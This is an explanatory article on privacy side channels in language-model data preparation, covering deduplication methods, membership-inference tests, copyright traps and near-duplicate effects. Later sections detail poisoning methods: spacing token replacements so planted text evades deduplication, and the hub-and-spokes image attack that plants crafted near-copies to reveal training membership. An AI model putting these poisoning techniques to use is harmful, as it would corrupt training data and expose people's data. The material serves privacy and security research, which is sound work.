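# Side channels from deduplication and other data preprocessing in language models

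## How training text is prepared, and what counts as a side channel

A language model learns to predict text by training on a very large collection of text, called the corpus, most of which comes from the public web. Before training, developers remove junk and repeated material (deduplication), strip out personal details such as phone numbers, and choose a tokenizer, which cuts text into the units, or tokens, that the model reads. Most of this work saves computing time and improves the model, and some of it protects the people whose words are in the corpus.

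Several of these steps compare one person's text with other people's. An outsider who can use the finished model or inspect its tokenizer can sometimes infer what the corpus contained from the effects of that comparison. An outsider who can also get text into the corpus can sometimes exploit the comparison to change the model. Researchers call this kind of leak a side channel because the information escapes through a component around the model rather than through the model memorizing a text.

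### One page through the pipeline

Suppose a village chess club has a forty-word web page listing its meeting times and its secretary's phone number. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves what it finds, copies the page, probably for Common Crawl, a public archive of web snapshots that many developers use. The archive holds multiple copies of many pages because crawlers return repeatedly to the same sites. For *Olmo 3* (2025), a model with openly released training data, the Allen Institute for AI started with 252.6 billion web documents and kept 9.7 billion, or about one in twenty-six.

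Quality filtering is the first step that can remove a page. Fixed rules discard pages that are too short or too long, contain too many symbols or too much repeated text, or are in the wrong language. For Olmo 3, these rules alone cut the pool by 84.6%. One customary rule drops pages of fifty words or fewer, so a forty-word page may be lost. In *CuraWeb*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a corpus at the Chinese company Meituan and lowered that limit to twenty-five words, after finding that the customary rules together would keep only about a third of their pages. After the rules are applied, small models called classifiers score each page for quality.

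Deduplication can come before or after these steps. The AI company Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), describes removing exact copies first, which reduced 245 billion raw pages to 97 billion documents. Removing near-copies then cut the mainly English and technical part of the pool from 111 trillion tokens to 53 trillion. Rules reduced that to 19.5 trillion, and classifiers to 9.7 trillion. *FineWeb2* (2025), which covers a multilingual web corpus, notes that developers typically deduplicate last because it needs so much computation. Its own team deduplicated first so that they could see the effect of each filter directly.

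Developers either mask personal details and keep the page, or drop the page. The Turkish pipeline in *MoganBert-TR* (2026) masks details in the same pass as quality filtering, and the retailer JD.com, in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), anonymizes them during rule-based cleaning. Both deduplicate afterwards, so the deduplicator treats two pages that differed only in a masked phone number as copies. *K2-V2* (2025) reports that its step for removing personal details eliminates almost no documents. The Allen Institute dropped whole files from the PDFs it collected for *Olmo 3*. One language model checked the first page of each file for sensitive details, a smaller one classified the type of document, and a set of rules then removed 4.9% of the files. Those rules keep a conference paper that lists its authors' employers but remove a bank statement.

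The next step is the tokenizer, which developers usually build with byte-pair encoding (BPE). The algorithm starts with single characters or bytes, counts every adjacent pair in a body of text, and merges the most frequent pair into a new unit. For example, "t" and "h" become "th". It repeats this until the list of units, called the vocabulary, reaches the size the developer wants. Beam's vocabulary has 151,936 entries. The text used for these counts can differ from the model's training text. K2-V2's developers tailored their tokenizer to English and Arabic, whereas Olmo 3 uses one derived from OpenAI's cl100k, so the frequencies behind most of its vocabulary come from text that OpenAI chose.

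Finally, the model is trained. It predicts each next token, and the training algorithm adjusts its parameters to lower the loss, a number that is higher when predictions are worse. Even after deduplication, developers often deliberately repeat the pages they rate highest. Reflection's 13.7 trillion distinct tokens, for example, became 23.8 trillion training tokens, an average of 1.73 passes over each.

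### Finding duplicates

The simplest way to deduplicate text is exact hashing. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short code, and identical texts always get identical codes, so a program can find copies by sorting the codes. Two crawls of a chess club's page get the same code if the page hasn't changed, but if the club adds a comma between crawls, the codes differ and both versions stay. Exact hashing still removes more pages than any later kind of deduplication. It removed 67% of the filtered pool for Olmo 3 and more than three quarters of the 184.9 billion documents that Li and colleagues started with.

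Other repeats occur inside pages that differ as a whole. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word sentence 61,036 times in C4, a widely used web corpus. Their method joins all documents into one long string and sorts every suffix alphabetically. For "banana", the sorted suffixes are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Repeated passages end up next to each other in the list ("ana" and "anana" both begin with "ana"), so one scan finds them all. Lee and colleagues removed repeats of at least 50 tokens. The Olmo 3 team used a minimum of 500 bytes, which removed 14% of its remaining text. The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) gives the example of a drop-down menu of month names that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl. Removing a repeated passage leaves the rest of the page in the corpus, with text missing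 where the passage was.

MinHash is the standard tool for near-copies. Suppose the club's page reads "the club meets every Tuesday at seven in the library", and the county's events site has the same sentence with "Thursday". Break each sentence into overlapping pairs of words. Each yields nine pairs, and the changed word spoils two of them, so the sentences have seven pairs in common and eleven distinct pairs between them. Their Jaccard similarity is the size of the overlap divided by the size of the union:

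J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 7 / 11 ≈ 0.64

Using longer runs of words makes the comparison stricter for short texts. With five-word runs, the two sentences share one run out of eleven, and their similarity falls to 0.09. The same one-word change in a 500-word page without internal repeats would leave the similarity at 0.98.

Nobody can compute this for every pair among billions of pages, so MinHash estimates it. A hash function assigns a number to every run in a document, and the program keeps only the smallest. Two documents have the same smallest number with probability J: the run with the lowest number in the union is equally likely to be any of its members, and the two minima agree only if that run is in both documents. Repeating this with many hash functions gives each document a signature. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) sets out a common configuration, with 112 hash values cut into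 14 bands of eight. Two documents become candidates if all eight values agree in at least one band, a trick known as locality-sensitive hashing. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − J⁸)¹⁴

which comes to 5% at a similarity of 0.5, 32% for the two chess sentences, 92% at 0.8 and above 99.9% at 0.9. The program then checks the candidates against a threshold of 0.8. Thresholds are the developer's choice, and they vary: JD.com uses 0.9, while Reflection verifies most candidates by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn one text into the other.

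Most pipelines then chain the matches into clusters. If page A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even when A and C would not match directly. A pipeline can therefore remove a page because of another page that is not very similar to it.

MinHash misses pages that say the same thing in different words, and pages generated from a template with the details swapped. To catch these, developers compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If each embedding is a vector of length one, the cosine similarity of two texts is the sum of the products of matching entries. For example, the embeddings (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) have a similarity of 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, so their texts count as duplicates under a typical threshold of 0.95. *GLM-4.5* (2025) describes adding this step to remove template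 pages that had received high quality scores.

Using embeddings to find duplicates produces more mistakes. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o label pairs of pages and found that 37.5% of pairs with similarity scores of 0.99 or higher were not real duplicates. To reduce these errors, they gave a page eight points for each neighbour in that range and seven for each slightly less similar one, and removed it only if its total exceeded ten, which took at least two neighbours. The error rate in the top range fell to 28%.

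Once a program has found a group of duplicates, it needs a rule for what to delete. Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish two such rules. Delete-all removes every copy in the group, and keep-one (their "delete-all-but-one") leaves exactly one. Recent pipelines mostly keep one whole document per cluster, but they choose it in different ways. Datatrove, a widely used open-source toolkit, picks at random by default according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), the Olmo 3 team kept the most recently crawled version, and Reflection ranks copies by source and quality. Delete-all has lasted longer in substring removal. *Olmo 3* presents keeping at least one occurrence of each passage as a departure from earlier suffix-sorting methods, and the Index SLM team added this as an option to Lee and colleagues' code.

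Even when deduplication keeps one copy of a document, the deleted copies can still affect training. The Fine PT-PT Web pipeline gives each surviving document a weight that grows with the size of its duplicate cluster, up to a cap, and developers can use this weight to repeat the document in training. How often a model reads the chess page would then depend on how many other sites had copied it.

### Memorization, membership inference and poisoning

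Memorization is a model's retention of specific training text. It shows when the model reproduces a passage or has unusually low loss on it. Repetition in the training data increases memorization, which is one reason to deduplicate. Lee and colleagues found that models trained on deduplicated data emitted memorized text about ten times less often.

Membership inference is the task of deciding whether a given item or dataset was used in training, and memorization makes it possible. In the standard test, a referee adds an item to the training set with probability one half, and the attacker, who sees the resulting model, guesses whether the item was included. Most attacks compute a score and classify the item as a member when the score passes a cutoff.

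Researchers evaluate the scores with two measures. The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that an attack scores a random member above a random non-member, and guessing gives 0.5. The true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate is the share of members that an attack identifies while wrongly flagging no more than a set share of non-members. An attack can do poorly on the first measure and well on the second. For example, an attack that identifies 10% of members with certainty and guesses on the rest has an AUC of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

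The false-positive rate matters because most texts that an attacker might ask about were never in the corpus. Suppose the attacker has a million candidate documents, of which a thousand are members. An attack that finds 60% of members at a false-positive rate of 10% will flag 600 members and 99,900 non-members, so only about one in 170 flagged documents is a member. An attack that finds only 20% of members, but at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, will flag 200 members and about 100 non-members, so about two in three flagged documents are members. Debenedetti and colleagues therefore report their results at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 0.01%.

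To choose a cutoff, the attacker has to know what scores to expect, and can learn this by training shadow models. These are trained on similar data, some with the target text and some without, and the attacker records each group's scores on that text. If the loss on the chess page clusters around 2.1 in models that trained on it and around 2.9 in models that did not, a loss of 2.2 in the real model is good evidence of membership. The same procedure works with shadow tokenizers, which take far less compute to train.

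Besides observing, some attackers can place chosen items in the data that a developer will collect, which is called poisoning. For web text, this can be as easy as publishing a page, though the page still has to pass the filters.

The strongest defence against membership inference is differential privacy, a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the distribution of outputs. Training algorithms usually achieve it by limiting the influence of each example on each update and adding random noise. Formally, a randomized procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible outputs,

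Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and delta (δ) is a small allowance for exceptions. If S is the set of all outputs that lead an attacker to answer "member", the inequality means that the attacker's true-positive rate can be at most e^ε times the false-positive rate, plus δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, an attacker who accepts a false-positive rate of 0.1% can correctly identify the target as a member at most 0.27% of the time.

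### What makes a leak a side channel

Debenedetti and colleagues define a privacy side channel as one where an attacker probes the components around a model to learn significantly more about the training set, or about other users' queries, than a similarly capable attacker could learn from the model alone. The attackers must be similarly capable because poisoning, or planting texts in the training set, also helps ordinary membership inference. An attack that plants texts therefore has to outperform other attacks that plant texts before the difference can be attributed to the deduplicator. Two of their four categories, training-set filters and input preprocessors such as tokenizers, concern data preparation. The others involve filters on a running system's outputs and queries.

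In computer security, "side channel" has an older, more physical meaning. An attacker infers a secret by measuring a chip's power draw, electromagnetic emissions or response time, and researchers have recovered the weights and architecture of neural networks this way. To exploit a side channel in data preparation, an attacker only has to send ordinary queries and read the answers, or look at a vocabulary file that the developer has published. This is more similar to the leak from deduplicated cloud storage, where a service skips the upload of a file it already holds, which lets the uploader infer that somebody else has stored it.

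The common cause is that a filter's treatment of one record depends on another record. A rule that drops pages under twenty-five words, or a fixed program that masks phone numbers, processes each page separately, so it would treat the chess club's page the same way in any corpus. A deduplicator, however, has to compare pages. Under delete-all, a stranger's copy of the chess page is kept if the original is absent and removed if it is present, and Debenedetti and colleagues built their attack on that difference.

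Preprocessing steps also differ in how much one page can affect the treatment of others. The Olmo 3 team sorts pages within each topic into twenty tiers by quality score, so a page's tier depends on how the other pages scored. But one page among billions hardly moves a boundary. BPE counts pairs across an enormous amount of text, so a single page will seldom change which pair is most frequent. In deduplication, a single matching page can change whether another page is kept.

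## Models trained with and without deduplication

A developer could end this dependence between pages by not deduplicating, but the model would then reproduce far more of its training text. To measure how much protection deduplication gives, researchers have trained the same kind of model on a corpus with and without its duplicates. The first comparisons, from 2021 and 2022, found a large benefit. More recent studies have found that near-copies preserve much of the risk, and that membership tests, a common way to measure it, are easy to misread.

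### The first comparisons

Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters: one on the original C4, one on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and one on C4 without repeated 50-token passages. They generated 100,000 texts from each model with no prompt, and counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a run of 50 tokens that also occurs word for word in the training data. After one pass over the data, 1.926% of tokens from the model trained on the original C4 were memorized, compared with 0.189% for the model trained without near-duplicates and 0.138% for the one trained without repeated passages. About 3% of C4's documents counted as near-duplicates, so a small part of the corpus accounted for most of the copying. Deduplication did not make the models worse at predicting new text, and sometimes made them better.

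The team trained only one model of this size on each version of C4, but a tenfold difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that the measure detects only exact copying, so a model that reproduced a whole page but changed one word in every forty would score zero.

When Lee and colleagues prompted the original model with the first 32 tokens of training documents that had duplicates, it reproduced the continuation almost exactly more than 40% of the time. The deduplicated models still copied more often on these prompts than on prompts from unique documents, and the team suggested that stricter deduplication might be necessary. They also noted that deduplication could delete an author's credit and leave the content, because text that credits an author often recurs across documents.

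In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) counted how often each 100-character sequence occurred in the training data of several models and how often it appeared in text the models generated. The models produced a sequence with ten copies about 1,000 times as often as a sequence with one. Drawing random passages from the training data would produce it only ten times as often. If the relationship is a power law, the rate grows with roughly the cube of the number of copies, and cutting ten copies to one would prevent about 99.9% of the regenerations.

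This part of the study compares different sequences, and text that occurs ten times, such as a licence notice, may be easier to reproduce for reasons other than repetition. Retraining a model on deduplicated data gives better evidence. Kandpal and colleagues generated a million samples from each of two models that Lee and colleagues had trained. The model trained on deduplicated data emitted about 20 times less training text.

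Doubling the number of passes over the data also roughly tripled the regenerations, regardless of the number of copies. Pipelines that deduplicate and then repeat their best pages, as Reflection's does, therefore probably lose some of the protection from deduplication.

An attacker who generates text from a model still has to work out which parts came from the training data. Kandpal and colleagues tested three scores for identifying these parts. Each score compares how well the model predicts a text against a measure of the text's general predictability, such as another model's predictions or the text's compressed size. The AUC reached 0.90 for sequences with many copies in the training data, but all three scores were close to chance for sequences with only one copy.

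The results are less reassuring at low false-positive rates. At a rate of 0.1%, the score based on another model identified up to 60% of heavily repeated sequences and 10% of those with a single copy, which is still a hundred times what guessing would achieve. The model had generated all of these sequences, so they are not typical of the corpus. Deduplication greatly reduced how much training text the model generated, but an attacker using this score could recognize that text almost as well as with the original model.

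### The Pythia comparison

The Pythia family of open models comes in two versions, one trained on the Pile, a public collection that includes Wikipedia, GitHub and PubMed, and the other on a deduplicated Pile. In *AttenMIA*, Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues (2026) ran membership attacks on both. Their own attack requires access to the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others. The attacker records how these weights change from layer to layer and how they shift after small edits to the text. The team then trains a classifier on texts of known membership to learn which patterns go with members, and tests it on other texts.

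Zaree and colleagues tested the attacks on code from GitHub and posts from the forum Hacker News, using models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters trained with and without deduplication. Deduplication changed no attack's AUC by more than 0.03. On the deduplicated models, the strongest form of the attention attack had an AUC of 0.99 on GitHub and about 0.7 on Hacker News. True-positive rates at a false-positive rate of 1% changed more, but in no consistent direction, ranging from a fall of 17 percentage points to a rise of 9. The researchers concluded that deduplication alone is not an adequate defence.

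This is compatible with the earlier findings. Lee et al. and Kandpal et al. measured the text that a model emits, most of which comes from heavily repeated passages, whereas a membership benchmark samples ordinary documents. Deduplication doesn't alter a document that occurs only once in the Pile, so an average over many such documents won't change much.

It is also doubtful that an AUC of 0.99 measures memorization. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) built the benchmark that Zaree and colleagues used, and ran five attacks on the same deduplicated Pythia models. They took members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its test portion. In most domains, every attack had an AUC below 0.6. GitHub was the exception. There, an attack that uses only the model's loss scored 0.66 to 0.71 on models of the three sizes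 that Zaree and colleagues tested. The equivalent attack in *AttenMIA* scored 0.86 to 0.87. Since the models and the method were the same, the most likely explanation is that the texts were different.

Duan and colleagues showed how much the choice of texts can affect an attack's measured success. They discarded every non-member that shared more than 20% of its 7-grams (runs of seven consecutive units) with the training data. On the largest model, the loss attack's AUC then rose from 0.68 to 0.88 on GitHub, from 0.52 to 0.67 on Wikipedia and from 0.51 to 0.78 on PubMed. The model and the members were unchanged, but the remaining non-members were less like the training data, so the model predicted them less well.

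Dates can have the same effect. Several benchmarks take their members from before a model's training cutoff and their non-members from after it. If the members are chess club pages from 2019 and the non-members are similar pages from 2023, a classifier could separate them by the fixture dates, without using anything the model had memorized. Duan and colleagues attribute the high scores in some earlier work to this kind of shift.

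The attention attack is especially vulnerable to this problem because its classifier can learn any difference between the two groups of texts. This also makes its advantage over plain loss hard to interpret, since the loss attack isn't trained on labelled examples. A good control would be a second classifier trained on the texts without access to the model. If it also scored near 0.99, the attack's score would not be evidence of memorization.

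On present evidence, much of the 0.99 AUC probably comes from differences between the texts. If so, the comparison of the two Pythia versions is weak evidence about the effect of deduplication. Those differences are the same whichever model the attacker queries, so the AUC could stay at 0.99 even if deduplication had greatly reduced memorization.

Membership tests on pretrained models perform poorly when the samples are fair, and Duan and colleagues offer two reasons. First, developers train on enormous corpora and use most of the text only about once, so a single document has little effect on the model. Second, members and non-members are hard to distinguish because their text overlaps. On average, more than 30% of the 7-grams in a Wikipedia or arXiv non-member occur somewhere in the training data.

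### Near-copies that remain

Authors who want to detect whether a model was trained on their work have a reason to exploit the near-copies that exact deduplication misses. A copyright trap is an invented passage that an author plants many times in their own work, sometimes where crawlers will collect it but readers won't see it. The passage exists nowhere else, so if a new model has unusually low loss on it, the developer probably trained on that author's work. Earlier traps repeated one passage word for word, up to 1,000 times, so a deduplicator that removes repeated passages would leave at most one copy.

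Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested traps whose copies are not identical. They generated 100 trap passages of 100 tokens each and made nine variants of each by replacing some tokens with plausible alternatives. They inserted each passage and its variants into a different public-domain book, then trained an existing 1.3-billion-parameter model for one pass over the 100 books. They compared the model's loss on the original passages with its loss on 100 similar passages they had left out, adjusting both losses for how predictable the text was to another model.

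| What each book contained | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine variants, 4 tokens replaced in each | 0.87 |
| The original and nine variants, 32 tokens replaced in each | 0.68 |
| One copy of the original | 0.59 |

Nine variants with four replacements each helped the model memorize the original almost as much as nine exact copies did. If the variants had not helped, the AUC in the middle two rows would have stayed near 0.59.

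Spreading the replacements evenly makes the variants harder to remove. If each quarter of a 100-token passage contains one replacement, no unchanged run can exceed 48 tokens, just under the 50-token minimum that Lee and colleagues used. When the positions were random, a trap needed eight replacements to escape removal. Someone planting harmful text could use the same method to get it past a deduplicator.

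Near-copies also occur without anyone planting them. Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30% of the sequences in the Pile that have exact duplicates also have at least one near-copy with no more than four tokens replaced. One in ten has as many near-copies as exact ones. This complicates the finding about sequences with ten copies. Kandpal and colleagues counted only exact matches and left near-duplicates as an open problem, so some of those sequences may in effect have had twenty copies.

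Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, later compared the effect of near-copies with that of exact copies. They recorded the AUC for models trained with one exact copy of a passage, then two, and so on, and used the results to find how many exact copies would produce the same AUC as a given set of variants. Across four models, including ones from Google, Microsoft and Meta, a variant with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced was equivalent to about 0.6 of an exact copy, and one with half of its tokens replaced was equivalent to 0.13 to 0.19.

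MinHash would miss even the first kind at the usual Jaccard similarity threshold of 0.8. A 100-token passage contains 96 runs of five tokens, and ten well-spaced replacements change 50 of them. If the original and the variant were separate documents, they would share 46 of 146 distinct runs, a similarity of 0.32.

Shared wording mattered much more than shared meaning in these experiments. Variants whose replacements preserved the passage's meaning were only marginally more effective than those whose replacements did not. Catching paraphrases with embeddings may therefore do little to reduce verbatim memorization.

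The later study also examined SlimPajama, which its developers had already deduplicated at the document level. In that corpus, a sequence with 1,000 exact duplicates also has, on average, 3,000 near-copies with about 10% of the tokens edited and over 20,000 with about half edited. At 0.6 of an exact copy each, the 3,000 closest would be worth 1,800 exact copies, so removing all the exact duplicates would eliminate well under half of the model's exposure to the sequence. This estimate assumes that the effects of near-copies simply add up, which nobody has tested at such numbers.

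Both studies continued training existing models on small collections with planted passages. The AUCs would probably be lower for a passage in a full pretraining corpus. The relative effect of a near-copy is a more robust result, because it held across different models, learning rates and attacks.

Developers could respond by lowering the similarity threshold. The researchers caution that more aggressive filtering could remove valuable data and hurt performance, according to *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (Ntumba, 2026), an article for their employer, Imperial College London. A lower threshold would also let one page trigger the removal of more pages, including less similar ones, which would increase the scope of the side channel.

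### Near-copies and false accusations

Suppose a developer never trained on a chess club's page but did train on a county events site that had copied most of it. The model may then have low loss on the club's page too, and a membership test may wrongly indicate that the developer used it. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measures how often this happens.

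Liu and colleagues took 200 articles from a news corpus that also contained near-copies of them, mostly because several outlets had run the same story, and 100 articles that had no near-copies. They fine-tuned 128 copies of a Pythia model, including or omitting each article at random. As in an ordinary audit, they set the cutoff for each article using models trained on neither the article nor anything close to it, so that the test should wrongly flag 1% of articles that were not in the training data. When near-copies of the omitted articles were in the training data, the test wrongly flagged 99.7% of those articles. The rate stayed close to 1% for articles without near-copies, so the near-copies caused the errors.

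A simpler test, with one cutoff for all the articles and an intended false-positive rate of 5%, shows why a stricter cutoff does not solve the problem:

| What was in the training data | Flagged at the ordinary cutoff | Flagged at a cutoff that allows for near-copies |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the article nor near-copies | 5% | under 5% |
| Near-copies only | 88% | 5% |
| The article only | 34% | 0% |
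| Both | 99% | 17% |

At the ordinary cutoff, the test flagged articles that were absent from the training data but had near-copies in it more often than articles that were present without near-copies. The stricter cutoff reduced false positives to the intended level, but the test then missed most of the articles that were in the training data.

How much this matters in practice depends on how common near-copies are. If π is the share of non-members that have near-copies in the corpus, the actual false-positive rate is

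(1 − π) × (rate without near-copies) + π × (rate with near-copies)

If only one non-member in ten has near-copies, the first test's rates of 1% and 99.7% give an overall error rate on non-members of 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 99.7% ≈ 10.9%. This is almost eleven times the rate for an auditor who promised 1%.

Liu and colleagues removed documents with a similarity of 0.8 or more and retrained, but the remaining near-copies still caused false positives. The intended false-positive rate was 5%, but the test flagged 92% of the absent articles with near-copies at similarities between 0.5 and 0.7, and 99% with near-copies between 0.7 and 0.8. Paraphrases with almost no wording in common raised the rate only to 10%, which agrees with Shilov and colleagues' finding that memorization depends mostly on wording.

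An auditor who knew about the near-copies could include them when training shadow models. But in a test with eight near-copies per article, the false-positive rate was still 70% when the auditor knew one of them and 19% when the auditor knew two. The auditor had to know four to get close to the intended 5%. An outsider can rarely be sure of having found even half of the near-copies of a text on the open web.

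Liu and colleagues therefore advise auditors not to rule on whether an exact text was in the training data unless they can exclude near-copies. The auditor can still report that the developer trained on something very close to the text, which the test detects well (AUC 0.98). Proof that the exact text was there has to come from other evidence, such as the training set or access logs. The weaker finding may be enough for a copyright owner if the near-copies are also copies of the owner's work. It is much less useful to someone who needs to show that a developer collected a particular page from a particular site.

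The attacks also make the opposite error. When Duan and colleagues replaced a few tokens in member texts, sometimes only one, with random tokens, the attacks classified the altered texts as non-members, often more firmly than they did real non-members, even though nearly all of the text had been in the training data.

The experiments with news articles used fine-tuned models, on which membership tests already work well. The tests are much weaker on pretrained models, so a negative result is weak evidence that a text was absent from the training data. A positive result could come from a near-copy in the training data or from a difference in dates between the texts being compared.

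Near-copies affect classifiers differently. Liu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on the same news texts for two tasks, with paraphrases of each target text in the training data. When the task was to predict the text, they could tell perfectly whether the exact target was also in the data (AUC 1.00). When the task was to sort the texts into categories, they could barely do better than guessing (AUC 0.53), because the model had already learned nearly everything from the paraphrases that the target could add. They found the same in image classifiers trained on near-copies of the target image. Researchers have tested the attack that deduplication makes possible on image classifiers, so those results may not hold for language models.

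## Poisoning experiments on deduplicated image datasets

Image classifiers are convenient for testing the attack because every training image has a label, and an attacker can supply a wrong one. Suppose an attacker has a photograph of a ship and wants to know whether a developer collected it for training. The attacker publishes an identical photograph labelled "truck" where the developer will collect it. If the original is in the collection, a delete-all deduplicator that ignores labels removes both. Otherwise, the planted copy has no duplicate and stays. The attacker then runs the trained model on the photograph. If the model classifies it as a truck, the planted copy was in the training data, so the original was not in the collection. If the model classifies it as a ship, the planted copy was missing from the training data, and the original was probably in the collection.

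Debenedetti and colleagues presented this attack at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2024. Against delete-all deduplication, it identified 98.0% of the target images that were in the data, at a false-positive rate of 0.01%. The best attack they ran on models trained without deduplication identified 6.3%.

### Attacks that need no deduplicator

Debenedetti and colleagues compared their attack with two existing ones, LiRA and Truth Serum.

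LiRA, short for likelihood-ratio attack, only queries the model. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, designed it to find members at very low false-positive rates. The attacker trains many shadow models, half of them with the target image, and records each model's confidence p in the correct label. Most confidences are close to 0 or 1, so the attacker converts them to log(p / (1 − p)), which spreads them out into something close to a bell curve. The attacker fits one curve to the models trained with the image and another to the rest, then computes

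Λ = (density of the real model's score on the "with" curve) / (density on the "without" curve)

For example, suppose the scores for the ship average 6 in models that trained on it and 4 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. A score of 7 in the real model is then e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely if the ship was in the training data than if it was not. Each image has its own pair of curves, so the attack accounts for some images being easier to classify than others. Carlini and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, including ships and trucks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA found 8.4% of members, compared with 2.2% for the best earlier attack.

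*Truth Serum* (Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, 2022) adds planted images to LiRA. The planted images are copies of the ship with a wrong label. If the original is in the training set, its label conflicts with theirs, and an example whose label conflicts with its neighbours' has an unusually large influence on the model. Correctly labelled copies would make the attack harder, because the model would then recognize the ship whether or not the original was there.

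One target was a photograph of a ship. Without planted copies, models trained on it were 99.99% to 100% confident in the correct label, and models not trained on it were 99.98% to 100% confident, so the two groups were almost impossible to separate. With 16 planted copies, confidence ranged from 0.4% to 28.5% for models trained on the original and from 0% to 2.4% for the others, so a confidence above 2.4% showed that the original was in the data. Across 250 random CIFAR-10 images, planting eight copies of each raised the true-positive rate from 7% to 59% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

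The gain was greatest for ordinary images. Four planted copies raised the true-positive rate from 0.1% to 43% for the 5% of images that were hardest to attack. Planting added little for the easiest 5%, where LiRA alone already reached 73%.

### Why absence is easier to detect

A good classifier labels most unseen images correctly, so a correct answer is weak evidence that it trained on a particular image. A wrong answer is stronger evidence that it did not, because classifiers make very few mistakes on their training data. Carlini and colleagues showed this on a CIFAR-10 model with an attack that uses only the loss. Guessing "member" for the 1% of images with the lowest loss was right 48% of the time, slightly worse than chance, while guessing "non-member" for the 1% with the highest loss was always right.

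The deduplication attack takes advantage of this by testing for the absence of the planted copy instead of the presence of the original. The result is clear because a model has little reason to call this ship a truck unless it trained on the planted copy. How well the model would have memorized the original doesn't matter, since delete-all removes the original before training. Truth Serum still depends on the original's influence on the model, whereas here the attacker chooses the image that the model has to memorize.

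Debenedetti and colleagues adapted LiRA for this test. They trained shadow models with and without the planted images and recorded each model's confidence in the wrong label. They then fitted one curve to each set of confidences, using multidimensional curves when there were several planted images. If the real model's confidences better fit the curve from the models trained without the planted images, the attacker concludes that the deduplicator removed those images and that the target was in the collection.

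This test gives a false positive when a planted image was in the training set but the model failed to learn its label. The attacker therefore wants planted images that are easy to memorize. Debenedetti and colleagues added a small checkerboard to the top left corner of each image in the version of the attack that uses several near-duplicates, which gave the model a simple pattern to associate with the wrong label. The checkerboard made the attack significantly stronger under both delete-all and keep-one.

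### One planted copy

Under delete-all, one planted copy is enough, whether the deduplicator looks for exact copies or near-copies.

Under keep-one, the deduplicator keeps either the original or the planted copy. If it chooses at random, it removes the planted copy only half the time. Otherwise, the model learns the wrong label just as it would if the original were absent, so the attacker can't tell from the model whether the original was in the dataset. At a false-positive rate of f, the true-positive rate therefore can't exceed ½ + f/2, or about 50% when f is very small.

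The 50% limit applies when the deduplicator chooses at random which copy to keep. If it always kept the older file, the planted copy would disappear whenever the original was present, and the attack would work as well as under delete-all. If it always kept the newer file, the planted copy would stay whether or not the original was present, and the attacker would learn nothing from its presence.

Planting more exact copies makes the attack less effective, because the copies are duplicates of one another. Under delete-all, two planted copies cause each other's removal even when the original is absent. Under keep-one, if eight copies are planted and the original is present, a random choice among the nine keeps a planted copy eight times out of nine. One planted copy also remains when the original is absent, so the outcome is nearly the same whether or not the original is in the dataset.

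### Hub and spokes

When the deduplicator also removes near-duplicates, an attacker can get around the 50% limit. Debenedetti and colleagues planted images that were all near-duplicates of the target but not of each other. They call this arrangement hub and spokes, with the target as the hub.

Their deduplicator compared embeddings by cosine similarity and treated two images as duplicates at 0.9 or above. A three-dimensional example shows why the arrangement is possible. Let the target's embedding be (1, 0, 0), and plant two images with these embeddings:

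- (0.9, 0.436, 0)
- (0.9, 0, 0.436)

Both have length one, since 0.9² + 0.436² = 0.81 + 0.19 = 1. Each one's similarity to the target is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so both count as its duplicates. Their similarity to each other is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because their other non-zero entries are in different positions and contribute nothing. This is below 0.9, so the deduplicator doesn't match them with each other.

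For any threshold α, the attacker gives each planted image an embedding with α in the first position, √(1 − α²) in a position of its own, and zeros everywhere else. Each planted image then has similarity α to the target and α² to every other planted image. An embedding with d entries allows d − 1 such images, and real embeddings have hundreds of entries. A real target's embedding won't be (1, 0, 0, …), but the attacker can rotate all the embeddings together to match it without changing the similarities.

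The attacker still needs images with these embeddings. Debenedetti and colleagues produced them by adjusting an image's pixels in 1,000 small steps, each chosen to bring its embedding closer to the desired one. This requires access to the network that the deduplicator uses, or a good substitute.

Suppose the attacker plants eight such images. If the target is absent, none of them has a duplicate, so all eight stay in the dataset. If the target is present, it links them into one group of nine. Delete-all then removes all nine, and keep-one leaves a single image. The attacker only has to distinguish a model trained on eight planted images from a model trained on at most one, so the deduplicator's random choice of which image to keep hardly matters.

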